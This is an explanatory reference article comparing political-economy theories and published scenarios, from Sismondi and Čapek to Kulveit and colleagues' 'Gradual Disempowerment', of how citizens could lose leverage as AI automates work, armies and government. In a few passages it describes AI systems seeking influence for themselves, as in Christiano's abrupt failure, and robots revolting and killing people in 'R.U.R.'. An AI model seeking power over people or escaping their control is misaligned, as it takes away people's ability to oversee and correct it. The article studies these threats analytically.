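# How Citizens Could Lose Their Leverage as AI Advances: The Published Scenarios Compared

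## What citizen leverage is and where it has come from

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to make rulers and firms listen to them because they provide work, taxes, spending, military service, obedience or votes that those in power need. For example, ministers who rely on income tax have a reason to care whether people have jobs, and a general who relies on conscripts has a reason to care whether they will shoot. Industrial states came to depend on very large numbers of people in these ways during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Voting rights spread to most adults in the same period, and political scientists have long argued over how much this dependence explains why.

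Since about 2021, researchers and essayists have reopened the argument by publishing accounts in which citizens lose their leverage because AI takes over the work that rulers and firms now need people for. In some, citizens gradually lose influence without anyone seizing it, while in others a small group deliberately takes power. These accounts share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues the aims intended by the people it should serve. Lock-in is a distribution of power that nobody can reverse in practice.

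### Need and law

The sociologist Emerson stated the underlying idea plainly in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. He argued that power belongs to a relation, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B wants something A controls more strongly, and less when B can get the same thing elsewhere. Workers can therefore lose leverage when their employer finds an alternative to them, even if they are just as skilled and as willing to fight for themselves as before.

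Dependence alone does not make a government respond to its citizens, though. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) model this as a simple game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, say by raising a tax. She can accept the loss, exit (move her money, work less, vote for someone else), or protest at some cost to herself. Her continued loyalty is worth L to the government. Exit is worth E to her, and accepting the loss is worth 0.

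The solution starts from the last move and works backwards. Suppose the government ignores the citizen's protest. If E is 0 or less, she stays anyway, and the government keeps both the tax and her loyalty, so it has no reason to listen. If E is above 0, she would leave and the government would lose L, so it gives way only when L exceeds the 1 it took. A citizen therefore has leverage only if the government values her cooperation more than what it can take from her and she has a believable way to withdraw it. Forced labourers can be worth a great deal to a government and still have no leverage, because they cannot credibly withdraw their labour.

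Citizens have several channels through which to withdraw cooperation or impose a cost:

| Channel | What rulers or firms stand to lose | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Work and strikes | Output and essential services | Need |
| Taxes | Revenue | Need |
| Spending | Sales | Need |
| Military service | Soldiers, and their willingness to fight | Need |
| Refusal by officials and police | The carrying out of orders | Need |
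| Protest | Public order and the look of being in control | Need and law |
| The vote | Office | Law |

Law can strengthen the channels of leverage that depend on a government needing its citizens. A legal right to strike, for example, makes a strike safer to join. But a rail strike hurts a government whether or not it is legal, and the legal right gives workers little leverage where trains run without staff. Voting, by contrast, removes a ruler only if officials count the votes, courts uphold the count and soldiers obey the winner. It depends on those people being willing to refuse a ruler who ignores the result, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether voting could still work once the other channels have weakened.

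### The threat of revolt

The British politicians who extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 had a fair idea of what it would cost them. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", and taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite agreed to extend the vote because it feared revolution and could make no other promise that people would believe.

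In their model, the poor can revolt only occasionally, when a slump or a lost war has brought them together. The rich can offer them money then, but both sides know the payments will stop when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because voters continue to set taxes in quiet years too.

The elite needs that solution more when the danger returns less often. Let T be what a poor person gains from a year of full redistribution, β the weight she puts on next year relative to this one, and p the chance that revolt is possible in any given year. The best promise the rich can make without giving up power is then worth β(1 − p)T/(1 − β) less to her than the vote. If β is 0.9, for illustration, this shortfall is 8.1 years' worth of transfers when revolt is possible one year in ten, and 0.9 when it is possible nine years in ten. A constant threat thus makes the vote less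 likely, because everyone can see that the rich will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state from Bismarck, while Britain, with a much weaker labour movement, got wider suffrage.

The British record fits rather well. Years of riots preceded the 1832 act, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the calmer 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to widen the vote again and failed. The 1867 act came after a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots, and it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson make a large exception for women, whose vote they attribute mostly to changed social values, so conviction as well as fear may have widened the vote.

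The theory that elites share power to make a promise of redistribution credible fits less well outside a handful of countries. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) compares synopses of 270 democratisations since 1800 with the rival explanations. Mass mobilisation preceded at least three quarters of them, but only about 5 percent probably fit the full theory, with South Africa in 1994 the clearest case. Far more often, rulers made mistakes while trying to keep power, and such mistakes figure in 74 percent of the cases. Louis-Philippe of France refused in 1848 to add even fifty thousand voters and lost his throne. Pinochet called a plebiscite in Chile, certain he would win, and lost.

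Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found a higher figure for 1980 to 2000, with 55 to 58 percent of transitions loosely fitting the theory. Much of the gap arises because they looked for conflict over distribution and did not test whether the vote served as a commitment. But they also found that roughly 30 percent of transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, where later versions of the theory predict repression.

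Treisman's result weakens the view that rulers are far-sighted more than it weakens the idea of leverage. He studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so his results don't show how many autocrats blundered and survived. And a blunder brings a ruler down only if someone is in a position to exploit it. According to his colleagues, Pinochet demanded a state of emergency after he lost his plebiscite, and they refused.

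Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back, and this weakness matters more for the AI accounts. In their model, an existing democracy therefore survives even if the threat of revolt disappears for good, while an elite that had never shared power would never have to. Real elites have sometimes taken the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and restrictions passed in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men. Still, anyone who uses this theory to predict the end of democracy has to add a reason why rulers would bother to withdraw a vote that people already have.

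### Taxes, soldiers and oil

An older bargain between rulers and their subjects was over taxes. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) argues that rulers were limited by what they could not see or reach. A ruler who did not know what his subjects produced needed local intermediaries or councils of notables to tax them, and had to govern partly by consent. Rulers with strong bureaucracies, or with dense populations within easy reach, could tax at will. Better information can therefore free a state from this bargain even while its people still earn money and pay taxes.

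Keane, reviewing *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, complains that Stasavage never properly defines autocracy and applies the word to everything undemocratic. Assemblies also gave a say mostly to notables. Parliament had been granting taxes for centuries by 1832, yet after that year's reform about 813,000 people in Britain could vote and about 23 million could not. Taxation may explain why rulers tolerated assemblies, but it does much less to explain why poor people got to elect them.

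Mass armies gave poorer men something to bargain with. Max Weber thought that democracy won in Europe because elites needed the masses to fight, and gave them political power along with weapons. This seems to have happened in Italy in 1912, when Giolitti widened the vote while conscripts were fighting in Libya. But Treisman finds that this explanation fits only about 5 percent of cases. War more often helped democracy by discrediting the losers, as the Falklands defeat discredited Argentina's generals, or by bringing in an occupier who insisted on elections, as in Japan. A ruler with an army of machines would no longer need to bargain with conscripts, but could still start a war and lose it.

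The tax bargain runs in reverse in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource like oil and only slightly on taxes. Its rulers can pay their police and officials while asking little of the population. In the game that Clark and colleagues describe, L has fallen because the citizen's loyalty no longer brings in much that the ruler lacks. Scholars still dispute the resource curse, the finding that these states tend to govern worse and answer less to their citizens. The dispute matters here because one of the main AI accounts treats income from AI as a new kind of oil income.

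### Refusal by insiders

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders, and so does anyone who wants to replace them. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer who learns of a coup wants above all to avoid a civil war and being on the losing side. He joins whichever side he expects his fellow officers to join, whatever its politics.

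This explains why plotters head for the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, and how a stronger side can lose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's case of Moscow in 1991, where the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's camp spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

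Orbach accepts the general mechanism but doubts two conclusions Singh draws from it, that ideology does not matter and that civilians hardly matter. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, the emperor's personal order turned the army against a rising that had been gaining ground. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major television station and made their broadcast, but they failed when President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Expectations seem to decide whether a coup succeeds, but crowds and beliefs about who has the right to rule help form those expectations.

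Most citizens have this form of leverage only indirectly, through the people whose cooperation a ruler or plotter needs. AI could reduce the number of those people, and the literature on AI-enabled coups starts from that possibility.

### Garfinkel's question

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, begins his February 2021 essay *Is democracy a fad?* with the history of states. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the normal form. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years. Ancient Greece had a democratic trend that lasted about as long before it died out.

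He then draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain what was special about the two hundred years. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a mob can't divide up a car factory the way it can an estate, and because owners can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere. They also gained from some things voters wanted, such as schools. But they had more to fear from refusing people the vote, because workers lived close together in cities, states relied on mass armies, and a disturbance in one place could stop production in many others.

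Under full automation, strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose under democracy, because a large class living on welfare payments would have strong reason to vote for redistribution, and educating those people would no longer make anyone else richer. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may have flourished because of temporary conditions between industrialisation and automation. He estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, but later cautioned against taking the number too seriously.

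Garfinkel's forecast warrants caution. A few examples of reversed trends do not show how often two-century trends reverse, and he notes that Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer. His economic argument relies on a theory that explains few of the cases in which democracy arose, which makes it an unreliable basis for predicting democracy's end. Still, whatever brought democracy about, automation would at least remove several of the things that make it hard to abolish. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that such forecasts underrate institutions, which have helped liberal societies through periods when earlier forecasters predicted crisis.

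### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the pieces interact. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of the authors above uses it. Suppose rulers concede when

s × D × q > C

where s is the share of essential work that needs citizens, D is the loss to rulers if all essential work stopped, q is the chance that people act together, and C is the cost of conceding. Set D at 100, q at 0.3 and C at 12. When citizens do 80 percent of the essential work, refusing them carries an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 × 0.3 = 24, twice the cost of giving in. Concession goes on paying until s drops to 0.4, where the two sides are equal at 12. Below that it stops.

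Between 0.8 and 0.4, citizens lose half their leverage, but the rulers' decision does not change. Observers who watched only what governments did would see no change at first, and then perhaps a large one all at once.

The break-even point also depends on the other terms. If surveillance halves q to 0.15, conceding stops being worthwhile for the state once s falls below 0.8. If q stays at 0.3 but AI makes the state so rich that conceding costs only 3, conceding remains worthwhile until s falls to 0.1. This is one way citizens could continue to do well after most of their work has lost its value. Now suppose one close-knit profession holds the last fifth of essential work, and its members act together nine times in ten. Its threat is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.9 = 18, enough to win a concession, though it may ask for nothing for anyone else.

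The inequality leaves out law, loyalty, shame and the cost of repression. It also holds q fixed, although people with less to lose may become more willing to act. It is useful mainly for locating disagreements, since two writers can agree on how fast s will fall but disagree about q or C.

### What to ask of each account

Accounts of how AI could weaken citizens' leverage can be compared by asking which kind of leverage citizens lose first, how fast they lose it, and who gains it. Office workers could lose their bargaining power without any change to the police or the army, while an automated army could matter long before most people lose their jobs. Garfinkel wrote about change over centuries, and some later authors write about months. Voters and courts that could respond to a slow change may not have time to respond to a quick one. The leverage citizens lose could go to governments, the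 owners of AI companies, a small group inside one of them, or the AI systems themselves.

It also matters whom rulers need last, because those people keep the power to refuse after everyone else has lost it. They could be soldiers, chip engineers or the staff of a single laboratory. Whether the loss can be reversed matters too. Workers who lose a strike can try again while their employer still needs them, but not once their loss of leverage is locked in.

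## Older stories of people made superfluous by machines

For about as long as there have been factories, writers have worried that rulers might stop needing their people. David Ricardo argued that if a nation's net income, meaning its rents and profits, stayed the same, it made no difference whether ten or twelve million people lived there. The Swiss economist Sismondi replied in *Nouveaux Principes d'économie politique* (1819) that, in that case, England could wish for nothing better than a king alone on the island, turning a crank that made automata produce the country's whole output.

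This king needs nobody's work, taxes or military service, and his subjects have disappeared, which was Sismondi's complaint against Ricardo. But in a passage that Hobson quotes in *Functional socialism*, Sismondi wrote that the real calamity was the unjust distribution of what the machines produced, rather than the machines themselves.

### Čapek's armed workers

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923. Its robots are artificial workers made of living tissue. Each does the work of two and a half men, and the price of one has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. Harry Domin, the manager of the factory that makes them, admits that workers everywhere will lose their jobs, but promises that goods will become almost free and poverty will end.

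Ten years later, American workers have revolted and smashed robots, and people have armed the robots against the rebels. Governments have since turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper in the play reports nine thousand killed and wounded in Madrid after robot infantry fired on a crowd. People have thus lost the power to strike, then the power to riot, and then their value as soldiers. The universities petition for limits on robot production, but the company's shareholders refuse, governments want stronger armies, and any manufacturer who keeps paying wages will go bankrupt.

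Owners and governments gain from this only for a while. The factory's head of research has secretly made a few hundred robots more human, and one of them announces that he wants to be master over people. The robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Because they killed the company's physicist, nobody left alive knows how to make more robots.

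### Wiener's slump and Vonnegut's engineers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. He expected the machines to take over routine judgement in offices as well as factories. He predicted that industrialists would buy them for a quick profit and get out before the crash, and that the resulting unemployment would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He thought this would take ten to twenty years, or less than five if there was another major war.

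Wiener also discussed a proposal by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, for a machine that would predict public opinion and work out a government's best move. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens, removing the ignorance that, in Stasavage's account, once forced rulers to bargain over taxes. Wiener was less afraid of such a machine acting by itself than of a few people using it to control everyone else. He tried without success to interest union leaders in the danger, but by the revised edition he had met business managers who took it seriously, and he was less pessimistic.

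In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), American managers and engineers have learned during a third world war to run the factories with hardly any workers, and machines do most of the office work too. Vonnegut had worked as a publicist for General Electric, and one of his characters cites Wiener by name. A reviewer noted in *A 1952 Review of Kurt Vonnegut's First Novel*, reprinted by Book Marks, that Vonnegut's rulers are the people who design and control the machines, whereas earlier American novels of oligarchy, such as Jack London's *The Iron Heel*, had put capitalists in charge.

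Test scores decide who joins them. Everyone else chooses between the army and a public works corps that does menial make-work, though nobody goes hungry. A review by the Libertarian Futurist Society (2005) lists what the useless majority receive: prefabricated homes, washing machines, television, health care and twelve years of free schooling.

The displaced workers in *Player Piano* have no means left of making the elite listen to them. They cannot strike, and a computer called EPICAC works out what the country should produce, so firms have no need to compete for their business. They still vote, but the handsome president they elect has the job of reading aloud whatever his staff hand him. Of the older stories, this one comes closest to showing people who keep the legal right to vote after their rulers have stopped needing them.

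The elite is shrinking as well. Bud Calhoun, who manages a petroleum terminal, loses his job soon after inventing a device that does it. Paul Proteus, who runs the huge factory at Ilium, later joins a rebellion led by other disaffected insiders. Crowds wreck the machines in Ilium, but most of the uprisings elsewhere fail. Before the leaders surrender, some of the rebels are happily repairing the machines they broke.

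Vonnegut does not really explain why the managers keep paying for everyone's comfort when nobody could force them to. They believe they are doing good, and the economy is so productive that generosity costs them little. This is the case in the previous section's worked example where the cost of conceding, C, is very low. The majority would have no protection if the managers changed their minds.

### A right to an income

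In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum on what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the car worker James Boggs. The committee argued that people get their share of what a country produces mainly by holding a job. It warned that this link would break as machines took over production, and that a permanent class of poor and jobless people would form even though the country produced plenty.

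Their main evidence was that the country had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but private industry had created only about 200,000 of them through its own efforts. They expected the private sector to add no significant number in the years ahead. They therefore asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and urged unions to organise the unemployed to give them a voice.

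The committee assumed that a democratic government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed. Its members saw poverty as the danger, and hardly considered whether the owners of the machines might become powerful enough to refuse the taxes that would fund those payments.

### Horses, pets and dormitories

In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison, between workers and farm horses. He predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as horses lost their role in farming when tractors first reduced and then ended the need for them. He wanted governments to share out the remaining work and supplement incomes. Such policies are possible because people, unlike horses, can vote and claim a share of the income from the machines, which limits the comparison.

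In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, about an elite that controls the machines and no longer needs the masses. The elite might kill them if it was ruthless, persuade them to have fewer children until they died out if it was humane, or keep them fed and occupied, like pets, if it was soft-hearted. Joy detested Kaczynski but found the reasoning hard to dismiss. He most feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves, and he expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030.

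In Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), software takes over the manager's job in a burger restaurant, directing the staff step by step through headsets, before any machine can cook the burgers. Robots later replace the staff too, and unemployed Americans end up in cheap government dormitories, where they get food and shelter but robots stop them from leaving. In Australia, people who own equal shares in similar machines live very well. The Americans had relied on wages for their share of what the machines produced, so they lost that share when they lost their jobs.

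### Frase: scarcity and hierarchy

Peter Frase, an editor of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, assumes in *Four Futures* (2011) that machines can do all the work. His four outcomes depend on whether energy and raw materials are still scarce and whether an elite still controls everyone else. A society of equals becomes communist if resources are plentiful, and socialist if the state has to ration them. If an elite remains in control, he calls the result rentism when resources are plentiful and exterminism when they are scarce.

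Under rentism, the elite owns the patents and copyrights on everything the machines can make, and charges a fee for each copy. These owners do not need workers but do need customers, so people who have lost their leverage as workers keep some as customers. But people without wages cannot pay the fees. Frase expects some jobs to remain for designers, marketers, lawyers and "guard labour", the people who protect property from everyone else, though he thinks software and drones could take over much of this work too. The owners might agree to a tax that gives their customers money to spend, but each firm would prefer the others to pay it.

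He also admits that the elite may not really need customers, since people who can make anything they want have little reason to collect fees. The elite might still charge them, perhaps because no owner holds enough licences to live without buying from the others, or because it enjoys having power over people.

Exterminism begins when there is too little for everyone to live as the rich do. The elite faces a large population that it fears and does not need. It can buy people off with welfare, but their demands will keep rising. It can retreat behind walls and guards, but these may one day fail. Its last option is to kill them. In the worked example, C rises as resources become scarcer, which is why Frase gives so much weight to their supply.

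His argument for killing requires people to be both useless and dangerous. People who can still storm the enclaves have some leverage left, and the elite could ignore them if they can't. His scenario also keeps some human guards, who can refuse orders.

In *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, an interview with the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, Frase calls the four futures ideal types and insists that political struggle will decide between them. He cites the eight-hour day as an example of what struggle can win. But employers needed the workers who won it, and Frase does not explain what would replace that need.

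### Smith: the end of people power

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014), the economist Noah Smith writes about soldiers rather than workers. He argues that guns gave ordinary people power because they were cheap and a farmer could learn to use one in two weeks. Rulers then had to motivate large numbers of people, and even Stalin and Mao needed mass support. Smith expects this to end when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale, and whoever owns the drones could then ignore public opinion.

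Smith raises the same objection to the usual remedy for mass unemployment, which is to tax the rich and pay the poor. Rich people with robot armies, whom he calls Robot Lords, could refuse to be taxed. He compares them to the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, who live off natural resources and spend heavily on preventing revolt, and he asks what such countries will look like once repression becomes cheap. At the end of the essay, the Robot Lords live in guarded compounds while everyone else stays close to starvation outside, because robots guard the farms and mines too. The Robot Lords have no need to kill the people outside, who pose no threat to them.

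The history is the weakest part of the argument. Guns were common in Europe centuries before most men could vote, and the need for mass armies explains few of the democratisations that Treisman studied. Smith himself notes in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025, republished by Asia Times) that the huge gunpowder armies of the 1600s coincided with better tax collection and stronger bureaucracies. Regardless of how democracy began, a ruler who needs soldiers has to worry that they might disobey, and an army of drones would remove that worry.

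Smith also doesn't explain how the weapons would pass from the governments that buy them to rich individuals with their own armies. If governments keep the weapons, the danger comes from whoever commands the government.

In the 2025 essay, Smith declared that his forecast had been vindicated by the war in Ukraine, where drones cause most of the daily casualties and very few infantry hold the front. He also acknowledged that people still pilot the drones, and that the supply of skilled operators limits how many can fly at once. He quotes the analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that casualties have shifted from the infantry towards drone operators and supply troops. By late 2025, then, armies still needed soldiers, though drones had changed which ones they needed most.

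### What the stories had and what they lacked

| Author | Leverage that goes | Who gains | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sismondi | Work, taxes, military service | The king | They vanish |
| Čapek | Work, revolt, military service | Owners and governments, then robots | Robots kill them |
| Wiener | Work | Industrialists, briefly | They are left jobless |
| Vonnegut | Work, spending, the vote in practice | Engineers and managers | The state supports them |
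| Ad Hoc Committee | Work | Owners of machines | They are poor without a guaranteed income |
| Leontief | Work | Owners of machines | It depends on policy |
| Joy | Work, revolt | A small elite, or the machines | They are kept or killed |
| Brain | Work, protest | Owners of machines | The state feeds and confines them |
| Frase, with an elite | Work, and under scarcity spending | The elite | The elite pays, excludes or kills them |
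| Smith | Military service, revolt | Owners of robot armies | They go hungry, ignored |

None of these stories relies on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, though the statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Vonnegut's engineers automate their own jobs, and Frase allows that computers might one day invent things, but neither writer describes machines speeding up their own improvement. People in these stories mostly have years to respond.

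Machines with aims of their own are also rare in these stories, although Čapek wrote about them in 1920 and Joy feared them. Smith rejects outright the idea that they are the thing to worry about, because humans already exist and many are known to be evil. Wiener and Joy gave rough dates and Smith wrote of "the next couple of decades", but none of them set out a sequence of dated events that readers could check.

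Many of the other ideas had appeared by 2014. Čapek had shown why no company or government would stop first, Wiener had described a state that knows its citizens too well, and Smith had made the comparison with oil states. Smith had also distinguished the elite's need for people from its fear of them, which most of the others conflated.

### What happened to the forecasts

The slump Wiener predicted did not come. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts American unemployment at around 6 percent when he was writing and around 7 percent in later decades, compared with 20 percent in the Great Depression. A reader objected that the share of men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5 to 70 percent since 1950. But over the same period men began to live longer and study longer, and many more women took jobs. Another reader argued that Wiener had been describing machines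 able to replace the average person's judgement, which nobody had yet built. That is a fair defence of his reasoning, but not of his timeline of ten to twenty years.

The 1964 forecast failed faster. The White House responded to the committee by pointing to a planned commission on technological change. By the time the commission reported in 1966, the economy was close to full employment, according to The New York Review of Books. The committee could have replied that military spending, which the Vietnam War was then pushing up, was hiding the problem, as its memorandum had already argued. But later alarms were also followed by strong employment. Unemployment was near 10 percent during the robot scare of the early 1980s and had halved by the end of the decade. According to IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Jeremy Rifkin predicted the end of work in the 1990s, just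 before the share of American adults with jobs reached a record high.

Economists explain this partly by how labour moves. The essay on Wiener quotes a toy example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten hot dogs in buns. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. If five units of labour move from hot dogs to buns, the same 30 units produce fifteen of each, and everybody still has a job.

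People also moved into work that had not existed before. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how machines take over some tasks while new tasks appear that people do better. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that since the late 1980s machines took over tasks faster than before, while new tasks appeared more slowly.

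These figures measure employment, which does not guarantee leverage. A car worker who loses a union job and finds one in a supermarket is still employed, but a strike at the supermarket disrupts much less. The old forecasts could therefore be wrong about unemployment even though some workers did lose bargaining power.

The explanation based on new tasks also requires that people do those tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Two members of the 1964 committee, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, wrote in a footnote to the memorandum that they expected machines to take the new openings too. They were wrong for the next half-century, but "The Intelligence Curse" argues that AI will prove them right.

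## Gradual disempowerment: influence lost without anyone seizing it

In most of the older stories, owners, engineers or robots end up in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, states and culture without anyone taking it from them. Companies and governments would replace people with AI a few at a time, with sensible reasons each time. No AI system would have to plot against anyone or suddenly become far more capable. They think the loss could be permanent and might even end in human extinction. They published the argument in January 2025, and a version of it appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, that July.

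Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described something similar in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He expected machine learning to make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, but to help less with goals they can't. A police force might get very good at reducing reported crime without preventing more crimes. As more of society came to pursue such measures, people would slowly lose the ability to correct its course. The essay also describes a second, more abrupt failure, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out this second failure because the paper had cited Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment was unlikely.

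Christiano's slow failure begins with AI systems that pursue the wrong target. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each system did what its designers intended.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence that nobody designed, because firms and states need people to work, think and fight for them. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and argue that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed human participation.

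This is close to the distinction between law and need drawn earlier, except that the paper groups consumer choice with the vote.

The claim that institutions serve people fairly well today can be disputed. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for choosing careers, defends it on the grounds that humanity has become larger, richer and longer-lived, despite wars and pollution. But the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when the majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. By 2026, some critics were using such evidence to argue that citizens' influence began to decline before AI, and that institutions already too weak to correct known problems would delegate to AI faster and notice less.

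If they are right, the starting point is worse than the paper assumes, but the mechanism still works. Americans became richer over those two decades even though they often didn't get the policies they wanted, so something besides the vote must have helped them, plausibly the need for their labour.

### The economy, culture and the state

Firms need people as workers and as customers. If AI does the same work for less, an owner who keeps human staff has higher costs than rivals and loses customers or investors to them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowering chatbot conversations, suggests that the first rivals may well be other people using AI.

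The same pressure later reaches the people who make decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price collapse because the AI systems had the better strategy. The board can still legally overrule them, but it will be reluctant to do so again.

Culture has been safe for people mostly because ideas could spread only through people. A movement that left its members unable to work or raise children would tend to die out. AI systems can write, compose and keep people company, so they could spread an idea whether or not it was good for the people who believed it. A media company that refuses to use AI will produce less material and tailor it less closely to each viewer, so it will probably lose its audience to companies that use it.

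The state relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments could tax AI profits instead, and would then have as little reason to represent their citizens as an oil-funded state has. They could automate much of the police and army. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, then have the systems draft those laws, and eventually rely on them to explain what the law is. Officials might come to see human judgement as slow or as a security risk, particularly if a rival state had stopped relying on it.

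Competition puts more pressure on some of these institutions than on others. A firm with high costs can go bankrupt within a year, but countries rarely disappear, and a tax office has no competitors. The argument is therefore strongest for firms and needs more support for states.

### How one loss leads to another

Citizens could use one kind of influence to protect another. Voters could pass laws that preserve jobs, for example, or customers could boycott companies that automate. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to oppose such laws, and can spend those profits on lobbying legislators and on media that make automation look attractive. Once law and opinion have moved in their favour, they can automate further and have still more money to spend on influence.

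The state has less reason to side with workers, and AI gives it better ways to watch and persuade them, so workers find it harder to organise.

This feedback loop could also work in people's favor, because it strengthens whatever change starts it. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who keep their money will keep their influence over culture, because producers will still want to sell to them. If he is right, their cultural influence depends on whether they lose their income.

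### Order, dates and permanence

Kulveit and colleagues set no dates and do not say whether people would first lose influence over the economy, culture or the state. They discuss the economy first, and job losses are the easiest beginning to imagine, but their argument would also hold if culture changed first. In the online discussion of the paper, one of them guessed that the limits on AI systems' legal rights would be the first safeguard to fail.

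In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo starts from the tendency of governments to attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. He argues that AI systems that select news to attract attention make this worse. Experts on slow problems leave or spend their time on emergencies, so governments delegate more to AI and become less able to check its decisions. The values built into those systems at the start then stay fixed, even as the public's values change.

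In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems together delay this to between 25 and 35 years. But the simulation assumes that lost capacity leads to more delegation, so its timelines illustrate the argument and are not independent evidence for it. Sahoo would protect the budgets of agencies that prevent slow disasters and require people to deliberate over some decisions, even when AI would be faster.

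*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people's disempowerment would be permanent only if they lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues make a better case for the loss of influence than for the loss of any way to recover it. On the second point, they argue that strikes, elections and protests would weaken together, leaving none of them strong enough to restore the others. This is plausible for a country in which all of them have failed, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss, and countries may not all lose these channels at once.

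### Humans would still own the machines

When Rob Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, he raised the obvious objection that if people own all the AI systems, they receive the profits. Davidson argues in more detail that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. AI could also invest people's money for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the economy to benefit from it.

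Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses her savings will recover if she can still work, but may not if she lives entirely on investments. He also doubted that ownership on paper would amount to control. Britain, for example, collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them.

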